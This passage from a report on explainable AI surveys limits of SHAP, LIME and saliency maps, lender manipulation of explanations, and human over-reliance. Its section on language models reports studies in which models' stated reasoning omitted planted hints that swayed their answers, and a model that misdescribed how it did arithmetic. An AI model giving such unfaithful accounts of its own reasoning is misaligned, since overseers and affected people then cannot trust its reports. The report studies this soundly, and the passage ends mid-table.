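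SHAP also has a substantive defense. Janzing and colleagues describe it as dividing the gap between one output and the average among the inputs. In the example with two inputs, a no for B does lower an applicant's chances if nothing else is known about her, and −0.125 reflects that. On this view, relevance and Shapley credit measure different things, and neither is the true meaning of importance. This defense justifies the formula, but it doesn't help a lender that must state the principal reasons for a refusal, because the lender needs to know what determined that decision.

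### What attributions can't reveal about a change

The examples so far involve particular models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about a class of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The result concerns someone who wants to infer from an attribution how the model would behave if one input changed a little. For example, an applicant might want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower her chance of approval.

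The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits it gives the inputs add up to the model's output minus the average output over some reference data. A method is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the credit it would get if its function were the whole model.

There are also two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary around the applicant's value and that some of the reference data lie outside the range she is asking about. The second is that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in any given way inside that range and follow a few straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

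One input is enough to show the idea behind the proof. Suppose a model uses only income, gives an applicant a 60% chance of approval, and gives the average applicant 40%. Any complete method must give her income a credit of +0.2, the difference between the two. The chance of approval might rise with income around her salary in one such model and fall in another. Her income gets +0.2 in both, as long as their predictions for people with very different incomes keep both averages at 40%. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any credit and any behaviour near the applicant, the family contains a model that has both.

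This limits every rule for reading the attribution. A rule has two success rates, one for models whose output would rise and one for models whose output would fall. Someone who ignores the attribution can make the two rates add up to 100%, either by tossing a coin (50% and 50%) or by always answering "rise" (100% and 0%). Under the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can exceed that total when each rate is measured on the model least favourable to the rule. The same limit applies to detecting whether the model responds to an input at all, so a credit of zero doesn't show that the input has no effect.

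The theorem is about the least favourable model in the family, and SHAP may be much more reliable on the models a bank actually trains, so the theorem doesn't show that SHAP misleads half of all applicants. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this limit with a result about averages. They take the very simple models a·xⁿ − x, draw a at random from a normal distribution, and find that with suitable reference data, the sign of the attribution is wrong for between a quarter and half of them. They also report experiments in which SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing.

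#### What remains possible

The theorems still allow some methods to show correctly how changing an input affects a model's output. Attributions do so when the model is just a weighted sum of its inputs, and a plain gradient does so for any smooth model if the change is small enough.

The most useful option is to change the input and run the model again. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, Bilodeau and colleagues give the chance that n random trials will detect a dependence on one input as

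1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the range of changes tested and ε is the smallest effect that counts. With L = 1, a range of 5% and an effect of 1%, five trials are enough for a 92% chance. If ten inputs may matter only in combination, it takes about 20,000 trials, which is still cheap for most credit models.

The 900 trees don't meet the condition because their output jumps. But each tree changes its output only at certain thresholds, so a bank can list every threshold for card debt and test the applicant's file with a debt value between each neighboring pair. This gives an exact answer for that one input without using SHAP.

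### How simple a model must be

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the doubts to other methods in a newer paper, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They ask whether people learn anything from an explanation that they couldn't learn from the decision alone. Before seeing the explanation, an applicant knows only that the bank's model belongs to a given family of models and that it refused her. The explanation rules out the models in that family that would have produced a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if this narrows down the predictions the bank's model could make on a random sample of other cases.

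For families with no limit on complexity, it usually doesn't:

| Method | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | All smooth models | Smooth models whose gradient is limited in size and can't change too fast |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a known depth |
| Counterfactuals found by ordinary search | Decision trees of any depth, smooth models | Decision trees up to a known depth |
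| Counterfactuals proved to be the nearest | – | All of these models |

The reason is much the same as in the income example. A flexible enough model can satisfy the explanation by adjusting its behaviour in tiny regions, and still behave in any way elsewhere. Adding more explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the result holds for any finite number of them.

Bilodeau and colleagues found gradients reliable for small changes. That result and the one in the row on gradients are both right, though they appear to conflict. A gradient is accurate if the change is small enough, but people can't know how small it must be unless they know how fast the gradient itself can vary.

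The last row is encouraging. If a bank can prove that no change smaller than the counterfactual's would have reversed the refusal, the applicant learns that the bank would also refuse anyone more similar to her than the counterfactual is, a guarantee that ordinary software doesn't provide.

SHAP is uninformative even for additive models, the kind Rudin recommends, if their curves can have any number of steps. It reports each input's contribution exactly, but an input's contribution at one value reveals nothing about the rest of its curve. This is less of a problem for Rudin than it sounds, since a lender with an additive model can publish the curves.

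If the bank knows that each of its 900 trees is at most six questions deep, the whole model is equivalent to one tree at most 5,400 questions deep, so SHAP is technically informative. But that limit is so loose that the explanation could still rule out almost nothing. Günther and colleagues accept that their test doesn't measure how much an explanation reveals, and they treat passing it as necessary but not sufficient. They also count only what people can conclude with certainty, so a doctor or bank official who accepts probable conclusions may learn more than the theorems allow for.

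### When the explainer has something to hide

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, base a different argument on the choices the methods leave open. They distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company that makes a skin cancer detection tool wants the doctors who use it to understand its mistakes, whereas a bank that has refused a loan would prefer an explanation that the applicant can't contest.

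Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for an output. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals describe different aspects of the model, and nobody can say which aspect is the reason. An examiner therefore has no true explanation to compare with the bank's. The bank can get an explanation that suits it, without lying, by choosing the method, its settings, the reference data and even the model itself, since equally accurate models may produce different explanations.

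The choice of reference data shows how easy this is. For a model that is a weighted sum, SHAP with independent filling scores each input as its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average in the reference data. Suppose a model adds one percentage point of risk for every $2,000 of card debt and subtracts one for every two years at the same address. An applicant owes $10,000 and moved in two years ago.

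| Reference data | Average card debt | Average time at address | Credit for card debt | Credit for address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $4,000 | 10 years | +3 points | +4 points |
| Applicants under 30 | $4,000 | 4 years | +3 points | +1 point |

A lender that does not want to discuss its use of addresses can compare her with younger applicants and name card debt as the main reason. The commentary on Regulation B already gives US lenders a similar choice of comparison group.

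A regulator could prescribe the method, the settings and the reference data. This would stop a lender from choosing a convenient explanation for each applicant. But the lender could still train ten equally accurate models and keep the one with the most convenient explanations. It could also alter how the model behaves in cases that never occur, as in the example where A always equals B. Bordt and colleagues say that if society won't allow companies any such discretion, it has to forbid opaque models. They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this.

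They also argue that checking the explanations wastes an examiner's time. She can check whether the explanations match the model only if she can run it, and if she can, she should ignore them and test the model's decisions directly, for instance by comparing error rates for men and women.

That is good advice for an examiner looking for discrimination, but it goes too far as a general rule. With 300 inputs, she needs some idea of where to look, and an attribution might give her one. Bordt and colleagues partly concede this by accepting that the examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as she designs them herself. Direct testing also doesn't help an applicant who can't run the model and only wants to know what to fix. The argument is strongest against letting the company that made the decision also choose how to explain it. As Bordt and colleagues say, it doesn't apply to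 a developer who uses SHAP to find faults in her own model.

### Showing that a decision was wrong

Even an accurate explanation may not help someone overturn a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines the common idea that a person can compare an explanation with common sense and object if the two conflict.

Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, which seems contrary to common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if common sense is right here and LIME's linear approximation fits the model well enough, the model must give a wrong probability somewhere near the applicant's case, though not necessarily for the applicant herself. Nearly every model is wrong somewhere, so the bank can admit the error and still refuse the loan.

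Counterfactuals have the same weakness. An applicant may learn that she would have got the loan with $10 less debt, and object that people this similar should get the same decision. If she is right, either she or the applicant with $10 less debt got the wrong decision, but nothing shows which. It is also doubtful that similar people should always get the same decision, because a bank with a 9% limit must refuse someone at 9.01% and approve someone at 8.99%. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar result for anchors, which are rules such as "people with more than $8,000 of card debt are refused" that hold for most cases near the applicant.

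They propose three kinds of evidence that could overturn a decision by the bank's own standards.

Disagreement between equally good models can be evidence that a decision is wrong. Suppose the bank retrains its model 100 times, changing only arbitrary settings, and 30 versions would approve an applicant it refused. Either those 30 are wrong or the other 70 are, so a version picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This is a fair reason for a human to review the case, but it is weaker evidence of an error than it sounds. The 30% applies to picking a version at random, not to this particular refusal. If she really is too risky, all 70 refusals are correct, including hers.

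Another is a mistake in the data. If an applicant can prove that the bank had the wrong value, and the model approves her with the right one, the bank can hardly object without questioning its own model. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) agrees that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find such mistakes. Telling the woman who wanted a delivery van that she needed $3,000 less debt would not have alerted her to the misleading entry about her address.

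The remaining kind is evidence that the model never used. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, she might produce dated drafts. The flag may have been justified by the text alone, but a teacher who sees the drafts should overrule it.

To use this evidence, people need to see the data about them, try other values in the model, and present new facts to a human reviewer. They would also need the bank to train equally good models and report how often those models disagree about them.

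## What tests of post-hoc explanations have found

Proofs show that post-hoc explanations can mislead, but not how often they do so on the models people use. To find that out, researchers need to compare an explanation with the true reason for an output, but usually nobody knows that reason.

### Testing without a known right answer

Researchers use several substitutes for a known correct explanation. They can give a model an artificial task in which only one part of the input could determine the output, or scramble the model and see whether the explanation changes. They can also ask experts to mark what the model should have used, although *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging, treats this as a test of plausibility, not faithfulness.

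Another common approach is to change the input and rerun the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes two such measures. To measure comprehensiveness, testers remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and record how far the model's output falls; a larger fall is better. To measure sufficiency, they keep only those inputs, and a smaller fall is better.

The two measures can conflict. Suppose a bank's model adds 6 points of risk if an applicant has had a bankruptcy, a court judgment for debt, or both, and 4 points for high card balances. An applicant with all three scores 10. One explanation names her bankruptcy and another names her card balances:

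| Explanation | Fall in score without that input | Fall in score with only that input |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 0 | 4 |
| Card balances | 4 | 6 |

Card balances score better on comprehensiveness, because the court judgment still adds 6 points after the tester removes the bankruptcy, but the bankruptcy scores better on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports such reversals among these two measures and a third, infidelity, which checks how well an attribution predicts changes in the model's output. A supplier's claim that its explanations are faithful therefore means little unless the supplier says which measure it used.

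### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used a test that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. They took trained image networks, including a large one for photographs, replaced the learned weights with random numbers one layer after another, and compared the new maps with the originals.

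Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, when a network of random numbers replaced the trained one. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while working back through the network, produced almost the same map from both networks, as did a combination of that method with Grad-CAM. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained model. People could easily mistake an outline of a bird for a sensible explanation of the label "bird".

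After the scrambling, the Integrated Gradients maps no longer matched the originals in which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it. But the bird was still visible in them, and someone looking at them might not have noticed anything wrong.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a network could only memorise the labels. Integrated Gradients still produced maps that clearly showed a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

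Later work qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the tests and found that every method that leaves gradients unmodified responded to the scrambling. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the task. In its tests, each picture contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and one network was trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. The right answer was therefore known, because a good map should highlight only the object that determines the label. Even Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks.

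A method can fail the test on one kind of picture and pass it on another, so a hospital would learn more by running the test on its own model and scans than by relying on a published list of good methods. Passing doesn't show that a method's maps are accurate, since a map can respond to the model's weights and still highlight the wrong place.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

In 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues compared saliency maps with radiologists' judgment. They tested seven methods on chest X-rays showing any of ten common conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Two radiologists outlined each condition to provide the reference, and three others did the same to show how well humans agree with it.

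Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its overlap with the reference was on average 24% worse than that of the second group of radiologists. The brightest point of its map also fell inside the reference outline 29% less often than the point those radiologists chose. The gap was largest for small or irregular conditions, such as lung lesions, for which the overlap was 76% worse. Grad-CAM had better overlap than the radiologists for two conditions, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

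The result for medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers is harder to interpret. The network detected these devices in X-rays very accurately, with an AUC of 0.97, but the brightest point of the map was on the device only about 36% of the time. Either the map was wrong about what the network used, or the network recognised such patients by something other than the device. Saporta and colleagues acknowledged that their test couldn't distinguish between these possibilities. The distinction matters because a hospital should replace a bad map but investigate a model that relies on the wrong thing.

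Three-dimensional scans may be even harder. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice of the scan that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. The researchers were proposing a rival method, so they had some interest in Grad-CAM doing poorly.

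Developers of medical models often don't run such tests. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* reviewed 61 studies and found that only six compared the explanations with regions that experts had marked. Eight made some other quantitative check, but none formally tested faithfulness. The most common approach was to judge the explanations qualitatively, which is risky if an edge detector's output can look like a convincing explanation.

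### Disagreement and instability

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same output, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. They mostly looked at the top five to ten inputs, so they considered two methods to disagree if those inputs differed, were in a different order, or had opposite signs.

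Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One, the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, has only seven inputs. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally worse on credit data with 20 inputs, and worse still on news text, where most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than 10% of the top words.

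On photographs, agreement between explanation methods depended on the size of the regions they scored. When LIME and SHAP scored large patches, their rank correlation was 0.90 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of about 0.001.

In a second study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations for the same output and said which they would rely on. Most had used explanation methods in their work. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were essentially that one explanation matched their intuition better. Relying on intuition is worrying because an explanation that exposes a fault in a model will often look wrong. Of the 14 participants who said they encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving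 them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

The methods calculate different things, so their explanations can disagree without any of them being false. But a bank can't use that defence if it presents one of the two lists to an applicant as the reasons for its refusal.

A single method can also give very different explanations for two nearly identical cases. Researchers can measure this by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input and finding the largest value near a given case. David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola did this in 2018 and found LIME and SHAP less stable than gradient methods. But Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues found that changes to a photograph too small for people to notice could move the area highlighted by gradient methods while leaving the network's label the same.

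Some instability comes from the explanation method. LIME alters its copies at random, so two runs can produce different explanations, though using more copies reduces the difference. Krishna and colleagues used 3,000 copies on the tabular data, enough for the explanations to stabilize, and still found that the methods disagreed. In other cases the model is unstable. If a set of decision trees gives very different outputs for $7,999 and $8,001 of debt, a faithful explanation should change too. A tester should therefore record whether the output changed sharply when the explanation did.

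A supplier can also manipulate explanations so that they hide what its model does.

### Tools that generate reasons for loan refusals

The most useful test for lenders comes from FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, and academics at Stanford. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested nine tools, five from companies and four open-source, that pick out the inputs behind a refusal. Each tool had to name four inputs for each of 3,000 applicants whom a model would have refused because it put their chance of default above 10%. The data came from a US credit bureau, and the models ranged from a logistic regression to neural networks with hundreds of inputs.

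Blattner and colleagues used two tests because they had no list of true reasons. In the neighbour test, they found another applicant as similar as possible on the four named inputs and checked whether the model would accept that person. If it often did, something other than those inputs must have mattered. In the change test, they moved the four inputs in the applicant's favour and measured how far her predicted risk fell. For comparison, they also ran both tests on randomly chosen inputs.

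The best tools used SHAP and named the four inputs that raised the applicant's risk most. The table gives average results:

| How the four inputs were chosen | Neighbours accepted, complex models | Applicants accepted after the changes, complex models | Neighbours accepted, logistic regression | Applicants accepted after the changes, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
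| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On complex models, these SHAP tools did far better than random choice, while LIME did only slightly better than random. LIME was much more useful on the logistic regression, where it beat SHAP on the change test, perhaps because it explains a model by fitting a straight line.

Two other tools also used SHAP but ranked inputs by the size of their contribution, regardless of whether they raised or lowered the risk. They did worse on the complex models, and with one of them 24% of the neighbours were accepted. This makes sense because an input that lowered an applicant's risk is not a reason to refuse her. A lender could make this mistake with one line of code, and a supervisor who asked only whether the lender used SHAP would miss it.

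An input can pass the neighbour test merely because it is correlated with the real reason. People with similar card balances probably also have similar payment records, so the model may refuse them because of their payments rather than their balances. To address this, Blattner and colleagues also changed the inputs most closely correlated with the four named ones. On every complex model, changing the four inputs named by the best SHAP tools lowered the risk more than changing their close correlates did. For the inputs LIME named, this was true only 56% of the time.

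#### Where the tools fell short

For complex models, even the best SHAP tools agreed with one another on an average of only 1.8 of the four inputs. Most of the disagreement among the good tools disappeared once Blattner and colleagues allowed for related inputs. For example, one tool might name payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late, but a notice could describe both as late mortgage payments.

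The tools were much less helpful to applicants who wanted to know how to get a loan. Changing the four inputs got at most 15% of applicants accepted by the complex models. Blattner and colleagues also asked companies to suggest realistic changes that would get applicants approved within a year, but these often weren't enough unless they were very numerous or implausibly large. With hundreds of inputs, each one usually matters only a little, so an applicant can fix all four and still be far from approval.

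The study didn't test the notices. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide some of the input names from the companies, so nobody could check how well the tools' output would translate into reasons an applicant can read. The models were also simpler to build than the ones lenders use. But the study showed that lenders can test their reasons without knowing the true ones. In its 2022 circular, since withdrawn, the CFPB told lenders to validate their explanation methods but didn't say how. These two tests would be a good start.

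### Language models that explain themselves

People can ask a language model to explain its decision. The answer is usually fluent and plausible, but the model generates it like any other text, so it may not describe what drove the decision. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that the size and secrecy of these models make gradient-based checks nearly impossible, and that researchers therefore compare inputs with outputs.

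Researchers can also test explanations by planting a known influence on a model's answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and had them reason in writing before answering. They added either worked examples in which the right answer was always (A) or a remark suggesting a particular answer. These influences lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the answer favoured by the influence, and only one mentioned it.

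In another 2023 test, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it to see whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the reasoning. The results varied a lot by task. On three of eight tasks, writing out the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, while on a set of algebra problems it did so more than 60% of the time.

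Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models that produce long reasoning before they answer. The researchers added six kinds of hint to exam questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. So in most of these cases, someone reading the reasoning wouldn't have learned why the model changed its answer.

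Newer models have since replaced the ones these figures describe. *Lie to Me* (2026) also points out that earlier studies each tested at most four models. It extends the hint test to a wider range of open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download.

#### Results from 2026

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. It tested whether a model's explanations help an observer predict what the model will do, by having other models predict its answers with and without them. The explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by 4 to 11 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. For example, if an observer would have been right in 70 of 100 cases without the explanation, correcting a third of the mistakes would raise that to 80.

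This is compatible with the hint studies. Suppose a language model sorts loan applications mainly by income but also marks down people who write in broken English. An explanation that mentions only income would help an observer predict most of the model's decisions, but it would not tell applicants with poor English what they most need to know, which is that their writing counted against them. The fact that explanations are useful on average is therefore weak evidence that nothing improper influenced a particular decision.

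*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested individual reasons more directly. Six small open models answered quiz questions by choosing among several films or people, each with a short profile, and then gave a reason for ruling one out. If the reason given was that a profile didn't mention the director's death, Rastogi added a sentence with that fact and asked again. If the stated reason was real, the model should now be more likely to choose that option.

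In one group of three models, adding the missing fact to the rejected option moved the choice to that option more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did, with an odds ratio of 3.6. The result did not recur in a second group of three models, or when the first group had six options instead of four. The strongest effect was unrelated to the reason given. An irrelevant sentence changed the choice more when Rastogi added it to the rejected option than when he added it to one the model hadn't mentioned. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

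Other tests use the model to help test its own explanations. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), a model first answers a question with its explanation in view. It then edits the explanation to support a different answer, and a fresh session answers the question again using the edited version. If the answer changes as intended, the test counts the original explanation as faithful. But the change may show only that the model follows whatever text it is given, and such a model would pass every time, regardless of what caused its first answer.

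*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) reported an earlier set of such self-consistency tests. The results depended heavily on the model and the dataset, and the paper concluded that people can't generally trust models' self-explanations. Post-hoc methods may be steadier. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared post-hoc explanations with self-explanations for deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. The post-hoc explanations performed consistently across almost all the datasets, while the self-explanations got worse on long records.

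*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that current faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. A language model can give different answers and different reasons when someone asks the same question twice, and asking for an explanation can make its answers worse. Repeating each test many times partly solves the first problem. The second is harder for a regulator to deal with, because a model that explains its decisions during a test may behave differently when it makes decisions without explaining them.

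### Tracing a model's internal steps

Researchers can examine a model's internal calculations instead of relying on its words. In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a substitute for parts of the network. The substitute expresses the network's activity as features, patterns that often correspond to an idea such as "Texas". They then graphed which features influenced which others on the way to an answer.

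When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, their graph of the model's internal steps ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". To check this explanation, they replaced the model's internal features for Texas with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This check is stronger than comparing an explanation with common sense because it tests whether changing the supposed cause changes the answer.

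The study also found that the model gave a false explanation of its own arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, it used one path to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

So far, tracing covers very little of what these models do. Anthropic said its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the examples it published are its successes. Even in those, the graph captures only part of the calculation. Understanding one graph can take a person hours for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a loan file or a patient's record may run to thousands. The substitute may also work differently from the original network, a worry people have about other post-hoc explanations too.

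*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to score how much each of 116 features inside a language model mattered, then artificially changed each feature and measured the effect. The scores correlated only modestly with the size of the effect (0.26 to 0.28) and didn't reliably show its direction. A bank that applied SHAP to a language model's internals, as it does to credit models, would therefore get much weaker evidence than it is used to.

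### Where the methods have been reliable

Post-hoc explanations have performed best so far on credit models with tabular data, when used only to identify which inputs, or groups of related inputs, raised an applicant's risk. SHAP identified these inputs well on both simple and complex models when it ranked them by how much they raised the risk. It was much less reliable as a guide to what would get the applicant approved.

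For images, plain gradients and Grad-CAM at least depend on what the network has learned, and Grad-CAM can roughly locate some large abnormalities. Grad-CAM is not reliable enough to outline a small lesion or to confirm that the network used the lesion at all. Language models' stated reasons help people predict the models' behaviour, but if they don't mention an improper reason, that is poor evidence that it played no part. Tracing can sometimes show whether it did for a short prompt, but takes too much expert time to use for routine decisions.

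## Whether explanations help people catch a model's errors

A faithful explanation protects people only if its reader notices when something is wrong, and many rules assume the reader will. US credit notices are supposed to help applicants spot mistakes, and US device law exempts some medical software partly because doctors can review the basis for its advice. Researchers can test this assumption by giving people a model that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow its wrong answers. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, uses the term "over-reliance" for following a model when it is wrong.

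### Why higher accuracy can hide missed errors

Most experiments report how accurate people are with a model's help, but accuracy can rise while people catch fewer of the model's errors. Suppose a loan officer reviews 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 900 are right:

| | Right advice she accepts | Wrong advice she rejects | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 720 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 770 |
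| With explanations | 810 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 840 |

The explanations make the reviewer more accurate only because she agrees with the model more often. The bank might be pleased, but a supervisor who relied on her to catch the model's mistakes would have a weaker safeguard than before.

Some favourable studies can't detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped, but the study used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI would have raised their accuracy.

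### Clinicians with a biased model

The best-known test that did include wrong advice is a randomised study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

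The clinicians judged two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73%. In six others they saw a model's estimates. For three of these cases the model was reasonably accurate, and for the other three the researchers had deliberately biased it. One biased model, for example, gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps marking the parts of the X-ray behind the model's estimate. The table shows the change from the baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

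| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were about 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the maps may have helped somewhat. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. According to The Hospitalist, most of the harm from the biased models came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed more conditions the patients didn't have.

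The researchers had tried to make the fault obvious. One map, described by Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians to notice that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image. The maps showed the fault and clinicians mostly followed the model anyway, so a lack of faithfulness can't easily account for this result. Jabbour thinks a clinician has to understand what an explanation means before it can help.

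This was an online survey, and the participants were younger than average. A clinician on a ward could examine the patient or order another test, but she would also have other patients waiting, so the survey may have understated the problem as easily as overstated it.

In another medical test, explanations added little to the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that the neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

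### What the combined evidence suggests

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured effects in standard deviations to compare tasks as different as diagnosing patients and spotting fake reviews. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

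The average conceals a difference that matters for oversight. If people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both. If the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, in which the AI was equally accurate:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
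| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

A little algebra shows why it gets harder to improve on a better model. Suppose a model is wrong in a share e of yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer overturns a share c of its wrong decisions and a share f of its right ones. Her review makes the decisions more accurate only if

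e × c > (1 − e) × f

If a bank's model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases and a human reviewer catches 60% of them, she corrects 30. If she also overturns 4% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds 38 new mistakes, so the bank's decisions would have been more accurate without her. An explanation is useful to her only if it helps her tell the model's wrong decisions from its right ones, and making her more sceptical or more trusting overall isn't enough.

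The finding on explanations rests mostly on comparisons between different experiments, whose results varied enormously, so the average could hide a real benefit in some settings. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites another meta-analysis that also found no extra benefit from explanations over predictions alone.

A newer result looks more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and pool 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People and AI together again did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. This time, though, working with AI improved people's performance more when the AI gave an explanation.

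That could mean that language models give more useful explanations than older systems did. It could also mean that their explanations are more persuasive. If a model is strong, people who follow it more often do better than they would alone, even if they catch none of its errors. The analysis can't distinguish between these possibilities. It is exploratory, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that studies with explanations may differ in other ways from studies without them.

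### Explaining refusals to borrowers

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers, has published an experiment with consumers, the intended readers of credit notices. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine being five different loan applicants and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision on each. Participants earned money for correct answers.

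Two of the five decisions were correct and three were wrongful refusals. In one refusal, the algorithm recorded a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. Another was based solely on a debt collection account, although the applicant had an income of £180,000. In the third, the algorithm ignored important information, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with sources and averages for past applicants. Another showed only the factors the algorithm had considered, how important they were and which way each one pushed. A third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact rule that produced the decision. The table gives results for the simple list, and then how far each of the others differed from it in percentage points:

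| | List of data | Factors | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
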